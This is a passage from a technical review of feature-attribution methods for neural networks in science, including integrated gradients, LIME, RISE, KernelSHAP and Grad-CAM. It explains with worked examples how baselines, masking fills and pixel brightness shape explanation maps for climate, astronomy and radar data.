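The researchers then replaced the constant shift with a checkerboard pattern, again adjusting the biases to keep the outputs the same. This time integrated gradients failed even with the dataset minimum as its reference, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. The minimum is one number for the whole image, so it cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, was the only attribution method to pass. Finally, Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift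 that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that the comparison was unfair because it shifted the data but not the zero baseline. Tan shifted the baseline by the same constant and recovered the original map. The same correction works for a patterned shift. If the baseline receives the same pattern as the image, the pattern cancels in x − x′ and the second network has the same gradients along the shifted path, so the two maps must be identical. Tan's conclusion that every baseline fails under a patterned shift therefore goes too far.

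Scientific software routinely makes such shifts. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin adds a constant, and subtracting a fixed background map from every image adds a pattern. Taking logarithms turns a change of units into a constant shift. Suppose two pixels of a density map hold 10¹⁰ and 10¹² solar masses per square megaparsec, and a network adds their base-10 logarithms. With a zero baseline, the pixels score +10 and +12. In solar masses per square parsec, the same densities are 0.01 and 1, so the scores become −2 and 0, even though a change in the network's bias keeps the prediction the same. The scores differ because zero in model units means one solar mass per square megaparsec in the first case and one per square parsec in the second.

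A safer baseline is therefore a physical image, such as blank sky or a specified density, run through the same preprocessing as the data.

### Hidden baselines

Input×gradient and LRP do not ask the user for a baseline, so it is easy to assume that they have none. For input×gradient, a first-order approximation of the network reveals the baseline:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The terms on the right are the method's scores, so its implicit baseline is an input of zeros. What those zeros represent in the original data depends on the preprocessing.

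Standardising the two-pixel example shows this. The values u = 1 and u = 5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so they become −1 and +1. To give the same output as before, the model must be 2v_A + 2v_B + 6, where v is the standardised value. Both gradients are 2, so input×gradient gives −2 to A and +2 to B instead of +1 and +5, as the third row of the table shows. Standardising has changed the baseline from an empty pixel to an average one, even though the user never chose a baseline.

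The same example is a problem for LRP because its basic rule divides by the sum of the contributions, which is now −2 + 2 = 0. The rule works only if the constant 6 also counts as a contribution. The constant then absorbs all of the output, and the pixels again get −2 and +2.

In deeper networks, LRP has no single baseline image to inspect. Higgs and colleagues explain that each neuron has its own reference, an input at which its output is zero, and that the propagation rule determines how to reach it. The basic rule shrinks all of a neuron's inputs towards zero. The α1β0 rule, which passes on only positive contributions, shrinks only the inputs that push the neuron's output up. It leaves the opposing inputs unchanged, so they get no score. A user who switches rules just to get a cleaner picture therefore also changes the reference.

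Input×gradient can easily use a different baseline u′ by multiplying the gradient by u − u′ instead of u. LRP needs more extensive changes. A plain gradient map needs no baseline because it describes the response at a single point.

### One temperature network, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues used a network that estimates global warming to test how much the baseline matters. Their data came from 80 runs of one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100. The network received a 10,512-pixel map of one year's average temperatures from a single run and had to predict the global average for that year across all 80 runs. Natural fluctuations differ between runs and largely cancel in this average, so the network had to detect the warming that all runs share. It was small, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons. After training on 70 runs, its average error on the other ten was about 0.07°C.

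They then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for a simulated 2022, using integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Only the baseline changed:

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Sum of the scores | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
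| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but they matter little for explaining why the Earth is not at 0°C. The deep tropics show the opposite pattern. With the same baseline, the two methods produced almost identical maps, probably because the network is simple and the task nearly linear. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, since the baselines alone may account for any difference.

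They interpret the 0°C map as a sign that the network has learned how heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet warm. This seems too generous, because the tropics are furthest above 0°C and would also get high scores from a program that simply averaged all the temperatures. In kelvin, a zero baseline would mean absolute zero, and the contrast between the tropics and the poles would be much weaker.

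The map for 2025 is better evidence of what the network learned. That year, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural swing in ocean temperatures, produced a strong pattern in the tropical Pacific. The two years therefore differed markedly there, yet the region did not stand out in the scores. The difference would have affected a plain average, so the network seems to have learned to ignore this fluctuation.

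### Real images as the reference

Instead of a single baseline, one can use many real inputs. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced this approach as expected gradients:

Aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over random draws of a training image x′ and a point α on the straight line from x′ to x. The scores add up to the model's output for x minus its average output over the training images. Because different images are dark in different places, a black pixel no longer automatically gets a score of zero.

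Averaging attributions over several references can give a different result from using the average image as the baseline. Take the multiplying model f = u_A × u_B and two reference images, each with 9,999 counts in one pixel and none in the other. In model units, they are (0, 4) and (4, 0), and the output for both is 0. Their average is (2, 2), for which the output is 4. For the input (1, 5), using this average as the baseline attributes −3.5 to A and +4.5 to B, which add up to only 1. Expected gradients attributes −1.5 to A and +6.5 to B, which add up to 5, the full difference between the output for the input and the output for the real references. The two approaches agree for a model that only adds its inputs.

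Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmarks with synthetic, correlated data. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, though mostly by a few percent or less.

The method needs more computation because it has to average over images as well as over points on each path. Bright sources make this worse, since a single one can dominate the average. Suppose pixel A has 9 counts in 99 of 100 randomly drawn reference images, but the last one has a star there with 99,999 counts. In a model that adds raw counts, this star gives A a score of about −1,000. If the model adds logarithms instead, the score is only −0.04. Repeating the calculation with a new random sample helps show whether such artifacts move.

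The researcher must also decide which images to draw from. For a network that separates supernovae from image artefacts, a researcher who samples from all training images is asking why this image differs from a typical one, while one who samples only artefacts is asking why the network classified the object as real. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that choosing a distribution instead of a baseline may only postpone the problem. That is partly true, but a set of real images is usually easier to justify than an arbitrary number.

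### Removing a galaxy from the image

Sometimes astronomers know exactly what they want to remove. In *Mantis Shrimp*, Engel, Byler and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate a galaxy's redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. The network uses images in nine wavelength bands: two ultraviolet, five optical and two infrared. They wanted to know how much the galaxy's light in each band contributed to the estimate.

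Filling a whole band with zeros would have removed neighbouring galaxies and the sky noise as well. Zero was also ambiguous in these data, because the preprocessing set negative pixels to zero and often did the same to pixels masked because of bright stars. The researchers therefore built a baseline for each image:

1. Standard astronomical software finds all sources that stand out from the noise by at least two standard deviations.
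2. The source nearest the centre is taken to be the target, because every image is centred on its galaxy.
3. An ellipse four times the galaxy's measured radius marks the area to remove.
4. Random values with the typical level and scatter of the source-free sky fill this area.

If the software found no source near the centre, a small circle replaced the ellipse. The researchers then calculated Shapley values over the nine bands, with the galaxy either present or removed in each. Nine bands give only 512 combinations, few enough to try them all.

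The galaxy's light in the optical bands tended to lower the redshift estimate, while light in at least one infrared band raised it. This fits the physics, since a higher redshift moves a galaxy's light out of the optical bands and into the infrared. The green band also became less important at a redshift of about 0.4, where a well-known step in galaxy spectra moves out of that band.

However, explanations can differ between networks even with a carefully built baseline. Engel and colleagues trained two versions of the network, one that stacks all the images at the start and one that first processes each telescope's images separately. The two were about equally accurate, but over much of the redshift range below 0.8, their average attributions for one of the infrared bands had opposite signs.

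The altered images are also more realistic in some bands than in others. Many real ultraviolet images show no trace of the target galaxy, so removing it from that band produces an image like many real ones. A galaxy that is bright in two optical bands but absent from the one between them is much more unusual, and the network's response may be an extrapolation.

### Is any baseline neutral?

A fair objection is that all these baselines contain information. Blank sky is evidence that there is no galaxy, and an average temperature map describes a climate. Tan points out that "neutral" can mean uninformative for people, for the dataset or for the model, and that a black image is neutral mainly for people.

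Some researchers therefore look for a baseline that is neutral for the model. Tan searches for an input to which the network assigns nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, similarly argue that a neutral baseline lies on the decision boundary, where the network's output does not favour one class over another. But equal probabilities do not guarantee that an image is uninformative, since a picture with strong signs of both a supernova and an artefact can also produce them. The idea also does not carry over to a network that estimates a number, because no particular temperature or redshift is neutral.

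Higgs and colleagues offer a better reply. They argue that an explicit baseline makes clear which question the explanation answers, so the baseline should be chosen to fit the scientific question. For example, the average climate of 1850–1880 does not have to be neutral to help explain why 2022 was warmer.

Even when the question is stated, the answer is reliable only if the network responds sensibly to the baseline. The temperature network happened to output almost 0°C for a map of zeros, although it had never seen such a map in training. If a redshift network outputs 0.7 for blank sky, the scores explain how its prediction differs from that arbitrary 0.7. Running the network on the baseline takes one line of code and should come before any attribution.

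Researchers may also be tempted to try several baselines and publish the most attractive map. Choosing the baseline before looking at any maps helps, as does repeating the analysis with a second defensible baseline. In the two-pixel table, B has a positive score in all four rows, so the claim that B raises the output does not depend on which row is chosen. A has a positive score only when compared with an empty pixel, so any claim that A raises the output has to include that comparison.

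## What goes wrong when parts of the data are masked?

Occlusion, LIME and other masking methods hide parts of the input to see how the output changes. They replace the hidden pixels with other values, so the user has to choose a fill, which is the same kind of choice as picking a baseline. The user also has to decide which pixels to hide together. The usual defaults for both choices suit photographs better than scientific data.

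### LIME step by step

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how LIME explains a single image by default:

1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. There are often about 100 of them.
2. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of losing its content, and LIME then fills it with its own average colour.
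3. The network computes an output for every copy.
4. Each copy receives a weight, which is smaller the more superpixels are missing.
5. LIME fits a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score, and the software usually highlights the five highest.

The analysis by Garreau and Mardaoui assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Step 1 assumes that patches of similar colour are meaningful units, and step 2 assumes that covering a patch with an average colour hides what was there. LIME's documentation specifies an RGB image as input, and the software converts single-channel data to a grey RGB image.

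The weights in step 4 should keep the explanation close to the original image. If a fraction t of the superpixels is missing, the weight is

exp[−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²)]

which is 1 for the original and 0.50 for a half-empty copy. With 100 superpixels, however, nearly every copy lacks between 35 and 65 of them, so there are practically no copies close to the original. LIME mostly describes how the network responds to half-empty images.

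### How one bright star spoils the superpixels

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. It first estimates how densely similar pixels are clustered around each point (Garreau, 2022, *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*). It then links every pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and cuts any link longer than a set limit. Pixels that remain connected form a superpixel.

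Quickshift measures the distance between pixels by both position and colour, so its result depends on the scale of the pixel values. It converts these values to a colour scale on which lightness runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). LIME multiplies the converted values by 0.2, while adjacent pixels are 1 apart in position.

Suppose an image contains sky at 10 counts, a galaxy at 1,000 and one star at 100,000. Dividing by the maximum brings all values into the range from 0 to 1, but the galaxy then differs from the sky by only 0.14 in colour, much less than the distance between adjacent pixels. Quickshift therefore treats everything except the star as flat. Garreau shows that quickshift splits flat areas into many arbitrary pieces. With LIME's settings, his formula gives about one piece per 576 pixels, or 114 for a 256 × 256 image. Random noise determines where the borders run, and a small galaxy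 ends up in a patch that is mostly sky.

Passing raw counts to quickshift causes the opposite problem. The difference between 10 and 11 counts is then equivalent to a distance of about 11 pixels, so quickshift tends to link a pixel to a more distant one with the same count rather than to a neighbour with one count more. The resulting superpixels are scattered and interwoven.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) points out that even in ordinary images, noise can change the superpixels so much that LIME highlights different areas. One reason is that the superpixels then vary widely in size, while LIME's weights depend only on how many are missing. If one of 100 superpixels covers 90% of the image, a copy missing only that superpixel still gets a weight of 0.9998 out of 1. The documentation of VisuaLIME, an alternative implementation of LIME, warns against using the default distance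 measure when sizes differ this much.

Splitting an object across superpixels also lowers the score of each piece. Garreau and Mardaoui study a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough, and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets a score of about 1/2^(p−1). An object inside one superpixel scores 1, but if it is split across ten, each piece scores about 0.002. A faint, fragmented galaxy may never reach the top five, even if the prediction depends on it entirely.

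### An average that keeps the light

Suppose a superpixel has 99 pixels of sky at 10 counts and one star pixel at 100,000. As before, the model adds log₁₀(1 + count) over all pixels. Before masking, the superpixel contributes 108.1 to the output. LIME's score is this contribution minus the contribution after filling.

| Fill | Counts per pixel | Total counts | Contribution after filling | Score |
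|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the counts | 1,010 | 100,990 | 300.5 | −192.4 |
| Median | 10 | 1,000 | 104.1 | +4.0 |
| Mean of the logarithms | 11 | 1,105 | 108.1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | +108.1 |

Filling the masked pixels with their mean count spreads the star's light instead of removing it, making 99 pixels of sky a hundred times brighter. The resulting score suggests that the star strongly lowers the output, when the star actually raises it. Filling with a blurred copy of the image causes a similar problem, because blurring also spreads the star's light over its surroundings.

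Averaging the logarithms gives a fill value that looks like sky, but the score for this model is exactly zero because the average preserves the sum of the logarithms. The ordinary mean would likewise give a score of zero for a network that measures total light in counts. The median works best here because it gives a score of +4.0, which is what the star pixel adds compared with a sky pixel. Filling with zeros gives a score of 108, of which 103 points come from the sky. Frank Kramer Lab's medical-imaging library, *lime pro*, fills with zeros. In LIME's own documentation, the only description of the fill setting is the word "TODO".

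Filling a superpixel with its median fails to remove a source that covers more than half of it, which is likely when quickshift works as intended. If quickshift gives a star its own superpixel, with every pixel between 80,000 and 100,000 counts, filling it with either the mean or the median produces another bright star. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important superpixel can score close to zero if the fill resembles the original. Averaging at least removes the texture of the fur in a photograph of a dog, but a star has little texture and stays bright after averaging.

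### RISE and its soft masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) uses random masks instead of superpixels. A good place to see the details is DIANNA, a free Python library that brings RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP to research data. In DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image*, the method draws 1,000 grids of 8 × 8 random ones and zeros, enlarges each to the size of the image by linear interpolation, and multiplies the image by it. A pixel's score is the average output, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

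Aᵢ = [1/(Np)] × Σₖ mₖᵢ f(mₖx)

Here N is the number of masks, mₖᵢ is the value of mask k at pixel i, and p is the chance that a grid point is 1. An irrelevant pixel's score is roughly the average output rather than zero, so only differences between pixels' scores are informative.

Interpolation gives the masks soft edges, with values between 0 and 1. In a photograph, soft edges avoid artificial outlines, and a mask value of 0.5 makes a pixel visibly darker. But for a star pixel with 100,000 counts, the same mask value lowers log₁₀(1 + count) only from 5.0 to 4.7. It also halves the surrounding sky's 10 counts, so the star remains 10,000 times brighter than the sky. Dimming the star to 10 counts would take a mask value of 0.0001.

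Such low values occur almost only where all four surrounding grid points are zero, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁴, or about 6% for p = 0.5 and 66% for p = 0.1. RISE therefore rarely hides the star when p = 0.5. DIANNA can choose p automatically by trying nine values and keeping the one for which the outputs vary most. This favours masks that change the output, but it doesn't distinguish changes caused by hiding the source from erratic responses to unusual inputs.

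Applying the mask after the logarithm hides more. Half of 5 is 2.5, which corresponds to 315 counts instead of 50,000.

In standardised data, multiplying a pixel by zero sets it to the mean. A mask value k changes a transformed value u to m + k(u − m), where m is the mean, which dims bright pixels and brightens faint ones. In the earlier two-pixel example, the mean of u was 3, so masking the faint pixel A with k = 0 raises it from 9 counts to 999.

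*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) shows that explanation maps can be misleading when masks hide too little of the image. The study applied several explanation methods to a network that detects tumours in brain scans and compared the highlighted areas with a radiologist's outlines. With RISE's default settings, the network still reported a tumour for 77% of the masked images. RISE therefore assigned high importance to too much of the image, often including the front of the head, which the random masks had almost never covered. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, RISE scored 0.10 and LIME 0.16, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. A map can score low and still be faithful to the network, which also seemed to react to eyeballs. But Grad-CAM did better on the same network, so the masking probably explains part of the gap.

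In the blog post *Masking time-series for eXplainable AI*, Meijer (2024), one of DIANNA's developers, warns that results tend to be completely invalid unless every point has the same chance of being hidden. In his example with three time steps, simple interpolation never hides the middle one. Shifting the grid by a random offset solves this. Meijer also advises matching the size of the hidden stretches to the phenomenon of interest.

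### KernelSHAP and occlusion patches

KernelSHAP works much like LIME, but it estimates Shapley values by taking the weights in the linear fit from the Shapley formula. DIANNA's *Source code for kernelshap_image* divides the image into about 100 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. By default, it fills hidden segments with the mean of the whole image.

Filling masked patches with the image's overall mean makes every score depend on bright sources elsewhere. In a 256 × 256 image with a sky level of 10 counts per pixel and 100 star pixels at 100,000 counts each, the mean is 163 counts. Masking a patch of blank sky therefore makes it 16 times brighter. If the model sums the logarithms of the pixel values, blank sky far from any star gets a negative score.

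Occlusion covers one patch at a time, so most of the image remains intact. However, it misses sources when either one alone would produce the same output. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two pixel values, and both are 5. Covering either pixel leaves the output at 5, so both score zero, while the Shapley value gives each 2.5. Detecting such cases requires covering several regions at once, which makes the image less like those the network was trained on.

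The patch can also be misleading. A square of zeros in a sky of 100 counts is a noiseless hole with sharp edges. A network trained on data like those of Engel and colleagues, where zeros often marked masked stars, may have learned to associate a block of zeros with a bright star nearby. The patch would then add evidence instead of removing it.

### Masked images as off-distribution inputs

As with baselines, the scores are reliable only if the network's outputs for the altered images are sensible. Hryniewska and colleagues cite experiments in which LIME's artificial examples differed clearly from the training data, and conclude that random changes are not a reliable way to generate such examples.

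A network can fail abruptly on unfamiliar input. DIANNA's tutorial *Model interpretation using RISE for astronomical timeseries data* uses a network that distinguishes fast radio bursts, which are short flashes of radio waves from space, from noise in a grid of times and frequency channels. The network still recognised a burst that the researchers had moved 10 time steps from the centre. When they moved it 15 steps, the network classified the data as noise with near certainty, perhaps because no training example had a burst so far from the centre.

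The tutorial's RISE map correctly highlights the burst. The researchers then added interference to one channel, at about one and a half times the burst's peak brightness, and the new map suggested that the interference was evidence against a burst. However, RISE filled the masked areas with the mean of the whole input. The interference raised this mean, so it changed the fill in every other channel too. The fill also put non-zero values into broken channels that the researchers had set to zero. When the researchers ran the network with interference in five channels, it classified the burst as noise, which is stronger evidence because this test needs no fill.

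### Better regions and better fills

The simplest remedy is to segment the image in model units. In the example with the star, taking logarithms before rescaling to 0 to 1 increases the difference between the galaxy and the sky from 0.14 to about 8. But the logarithm also magnifies noise in nearly empty areas, where pixels with 0 and 2 counts end up 1.7 apart, more than the spatial distance between adjacent pixels. Smoothing the image before segmentation helps, but it can merge small sources with the sky.

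Researchers can also define the regions themselves. LIME accepts a custom segmentation function, and LIMEcraft lets users draw regions or upload a mask, such as the outlines of lung lesions. Astronomers could use the outlines in a source catalogue, and cosmologists could separate voids from halos. For time series, *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) proposes masking frequency bands instead of time steps, because many signals are hard to interpret moment by moment.

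Explanations based on predefined regions can assign importance only to those regions. If the network relies on a seam between two detector chips, an explanation that scores only galaxies will not reveal it. Dividing the remaining background into regions as well could reveal the seam.

Real background is often the best fill for masked regions. Engel and colleagues used random sky-like values, but copying a real patch of blank sky also preserves any correlation between neighbouring pixels. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module*, from another explanation library, can place superpixels on top of real images. Averaging over several fills reduces the influence of any one.

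Replacing one patch of empty sky with another is a useful control because it should barely change the output. If the output changes substantially, the scores of real sources also contain an effect of similar size that is unrelated to the sources.

Maps of cosmic matter are harder to mask because they have no background separate from the signal. Replacing a halo with a piece of void leaves the surrounding filaments disconnected and lowers the total mass. A network that estimates the average density may respond to either change.

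Inpainting fills a masked gap by extending its surroundings. When a user removes an object, LIMEcraft fits a smooth surface to the edges of the gap. The filled patch has no noise, and if the mask cuts through a star's outer glow, the surface continues the glow inwards. Blake and colleagues suggest using a generative network to replace tumours with healthy-looking tissue. The result could look much more realistic, but the generative network's errors would then affect the explanation. The network might even redraw the missing object if its presence can be inferred from the surroundings.

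### Masking options in DIANNA

Ranguelova, Meijer and colleagues (2022), in *DIANNA*, designed the library for researchers in any field, including those without expertise in AI. This makes its defaults important, because many users will keep them. The documentation for version 1.7.0 and the published code give these options for images:

| Method | Default regions | Default fill | What the user can change |
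|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Quickshift superpixels | Mean of each superpixel | Segmentation function, one fill colour |
| RISE | Soft masks from an 8 × 8 grid | Multiplication towards zero | Grid size, share of grid points kept |
| KernelSHAP | About 100 SLIC segments | Mean of the whole image | Number and compactness of segments, fill value |

All three also accept a preprocessing function, which DIANNA runs after masking. Segmentation, fill values and soft masking therefore use the units of the data passed in. These are counts if the user passes raw counts and takes the logarithm in the preprocessing function, and log units if the user takes the logarithm beforehand.

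The same order makes it possible to add the missing fill option to RISE. The user subtracts a background image b from the data before passing them to DIANNA, and adds b back in the preprocessing function. A mask value m then produces

m(x − b) + b = mx + (1 − m)b

so a hidden pixel takes the background value instead of zero. For time series this is unnecessary, since DIANNA's *Source code for rise_timeseries* accepts either the mean or a custom fill function.

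DIANNA's version of LIME also needs care. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* specifies input values between 0 and 255 and sets the kernel width to 25, compared with 0.25 in LIME. Even an almost completely masked copy of the image then has a weight above 0.999, so each score is essentially the average output with the superpixel minus the average output without it, with no preference for copies close to the original. In the graphical dashboard, DIANNA's *Source code for _models_image* multiplies the image by 256 before running LIME but not before running RISE. Log values from 0 to 5 would reach quickshift as 0 to 1,280.

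DIANNA's *Tutorials* warn that all three methods are sensitive to their settings, and advise using more masks if two runs of RISE with the same settings give very different maps. Agreement between runs rules out only random error, because a poor choice of fill for the masked pixels produces the same wrong map every time.

A toy model that uses only one known region is also a useful test of the software. The published KernelSHAP code appears to number the segments differently when it hides them and when it draws the map, which would give each segment another segment's score. On a real image, researchers could easily mistake this error for a surprising discovery.

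## When does a heatmap only follow the brightest pixels?

Grad-CAM and other class activation map methods build their heatmaps from feature maps inside the network. These heatmaps usually show a smooth patch of colour over an obvious object, which is easier to read than a speckled gradient map. However, a bright object can dominate the heatmap even if the network's prediction does not depend on it.

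### How brightness gets into the map

A convolutional layer multiplies the values in each image patch by learned weights and adds the results. Without further corrections, a patch ten times as bright gives an activation ten times as large. Grad-CAM then weights each whole feature map by its average gradient. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces misleading maps to this averaging, because a network can use the same feature differently in different places.

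The two-pixel example shows the problem. Suppose a feature map simply copies the model-unit values, 1 at pixel A and 5 at pixel B, and the final layer uses only A:

f = 1 × u_A + 0 × u_B = 1

The gradients are 1 for A and 0 for B, so their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives 0.5 to A and 2.5 to B, so B scores five times as high as A, even though only A affects the output. With raw counts as input, B would score 11,000 times as high as A. If the weight of B were −0.5 instead of 0, the average gradient would be 0.25 and B would still score +1.25, although it would lower the output by 2.5.

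Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own location before adding anything up. It gives 1 and 0 in the first case, and 1 and −2.5 in the second.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that Grad-CAM can highlight bright areas even in an untrained network that cannot use them. Their network has one convolutional layer with random filters, followed by pooling and a single linear layer that is cut off from the lower half of the image. With more than 20 filters, the expected score at any location is at least a constant times

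‖m‖ = √(Σ mᵢ²)

where m is the patch of the image at that location. The bound grows with the patch's brightness, and it also applies in the half that the network cannot use. The final ReLU is partly responsible. With random weights, the sum at a given location is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU removes the negative sums and leaves only apparent evidence for the class.

To test whether training fixes this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a photograph classifier whose final layers received nothing from the bottom 24% of the image. Each test image showed one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. They divided the size of the heatmap in the hidden part (the square root of its summed squares) by the size of the whole heatmap. This ratio was 23% for Grad-CAM, 29% for a variant called Grad-CAM++, 20% for Score-CAM and zero for HiResCAM.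 A uniform heatmap would have scored 49%, so the first three methods favoured the visible part, but they all highlighted some pixels that could not have affected the output. HiResCAM highlighted too little, leaving 61% of the image blank.

Grad-CAM has this problem only in some networks. Many modern networks average each feature map over the whole image before the final layer. The gradient is then the same at every location in a feature map, and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for these networks. If only one layer follows the averaging, each location's score is proportional to what that location adds to the output.

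Even then, the scores belong to the cells of a coarse grid. In the classifier of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a grid of 14 × 14 cells represents an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell is 16 pixels wide and responds to an even larger area. Software interpolates the grid to the size of the image, so a single bright star can colour a patch that includes a faint galaxy several pixels away. In a breast-scan example from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Grad-CAM likewise spread its scores more widely around a malignant lesion than other class-specific methods did.

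Dark regions can also score highly. A filter with negative weights and a positive bias responds most strongly where the input is empty, so a network may well learn to detect voids. A class activation map can then highlight them.

### How Score-CAM multiplies the problem

Score-CAM replaces Grad-CAM's average gradient with a masking test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, describe these steps:

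1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image.
2. Rescale it so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1.
3. Multiply the image by this mask and run the network on the result.
4. Subtract the output for a baseline image to get the feature map's score, S.
5. Turn the scores into weights, αₖ = exp(Sₖ)/Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ), and add up the weighted feature maps.

Brightness affects the heatmap twice, first through the feature maps and again through the masks made from them. In the earlier example image, the sky is at 10 counts, a galaxy at 1,000 and a star at 100,000. If a feature map follows these counts, rescaling it gives a mask that is 1 at the star, 0.01 at the galaxy and 0 in the sky. Applying the mask leaves the star at full brightness but dims the galaxy to 10 counts, the original level of the sky. The network's response to the masked image therefore provides almost no information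 about the galaxy.

Taking the logarithm first helps. The mask value at the galaxy is then 0.49, and multiplying the log values by the mask leaves the galaxy with about 30 counts. The star is still unchanged. As with RISE, the masks also pull hidden pixels towards zero, and what zero represents depends on the input transform.

The exponential in step 5 also limits how much the weights can differ. If the output is a probability between 0 and 1, two scores can differ by at most 1, so no feature map can get more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. If a network that estimates redshift had outputs that differed by only 0.01 between masks, the weights would differ by about 1%. Score-CAM would then add up all feature maps almost equally, regardless of which ones the network relies on. The exponential also makes every weight positive, so a feature map that counts against the class is never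 subtracted.

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 photographs and found that it picked out useful regions. They kept the half of each image that the map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The smaller drop is evidence that Score-CAM's maps are faithful, but the test hides pixels in much the same way as Score-CAM does, so it may favour Score-CAM.

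### Radio galaxies: a benchmark judged by eye

A heatmap that follows the brightest pixels is faithful when the network itself relies on bright regions. This may be true of networks that classify radio galaxies, whose central black holes drive jets that glow at radio wavelengths. Astronomers divide these galaxies into two Fanaroff–Riley types by where they are brightest. FRI galaxies are brightest near the centre and have jets that fade with distance, while FRII galaxies have lobes with bright outer edges.

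Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods*, trained networks to tell FRI from FRII galaxies using 770 images from the MiraBest collection. They applied ten explanation methods to Xception, the most accurate network. These included plain gradients, several versions of integrated gradients and three class activation methods. They then inspected the maps for three galaxies of each type.

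Score-CAM was the preferred method, followed by Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM, because these three highlighted the centres of FRI galaxies and the outer regions of FRII galaxies. Most other maps were noisy or highlighted entire columns of pixels.

The raw images would have passed the same inspection. The position of the brightest emission defines the two types, so the images themselves are brightest at the centre of an FRI galaxy and in the lobes of an FRII galaxy. Agreement with astrophysics therefore cannot show whether a heatmap reflects what the network used or only where the galaxy is bright. *RGC* (2025), which describes another classifier of radio sources, similarly draws Grad-CAM contours over the images and treats their overlap with the source as a sign that the network focused on the source's physical structure.

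The noisy maps might even be more accurate, though six images judged by eye are not enough to tell. If the network responds to background noise, a faithful gradient map will be noisy, and a smooth map will hide the problem.

There are still reasons to think the preferred maps are at least partly right. Atemkeng and colleagues found that principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of pixels that vary most, already separated the two types clearly, so the pattern of brightness seems to be enough to tell them apart. The standard Xception network also averages its feature maps before the final layer, so if the researchers kept that design, Grad-CAM's averaging did no harm here. Score-CAM, their first choice, has no such guarantee. Atemkeng and colleagues call for quantitative metrics alongside visual inspection in future work.

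### Radar images: a different ranking

Grad-CAM did much worse in Su, Cui and colleagues (2022), *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification*. They trained a network to sort satellite radar images of Chinese cities into ten kinds of urban area, with about 84% accuracy. They compared eight explanation methods on two sets of images recorded with different radar polarisations.

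Su and colleagues' main measure, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation after a slight disturbance of the input, so lower values are better. Occlusion did best, with 0.018 and 0.020 on the two sets, and Grad-CAM did worst, with 0.45 and 0.49. Integrated gradients came third on one set and fourth on the other, but they recommended it along with occlusion, partly because both clearly marked the airstrip in an example image of an airport.

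Max-Sensitivity measures stability, however, so a map that never changed would get a perfect score of zero. The second measure was the heatmap's file size, a rough indication of how much information it contains, with smaller files scoring better. Grad-CAM was among the three best methods at about 15 kilobytes, compared with 4 for occlusion and 52 for the worst method, but a blank map would score even better. Neither measure tests faithfulness, so the study does not show that Grad-CAM misrepresented the network.

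In the airport example, Grad-CAM seemed to highlight the airstrip less on one of the two polarisations. Runways usually look dark in radar images because their smooth surface reflects the signal away from the satellite, so a heatmap that follows brightness would tend to miss them. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would help reconcile their result with the radio galaxy results, where the defining features are bright.

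### Watermarks the network had never seen

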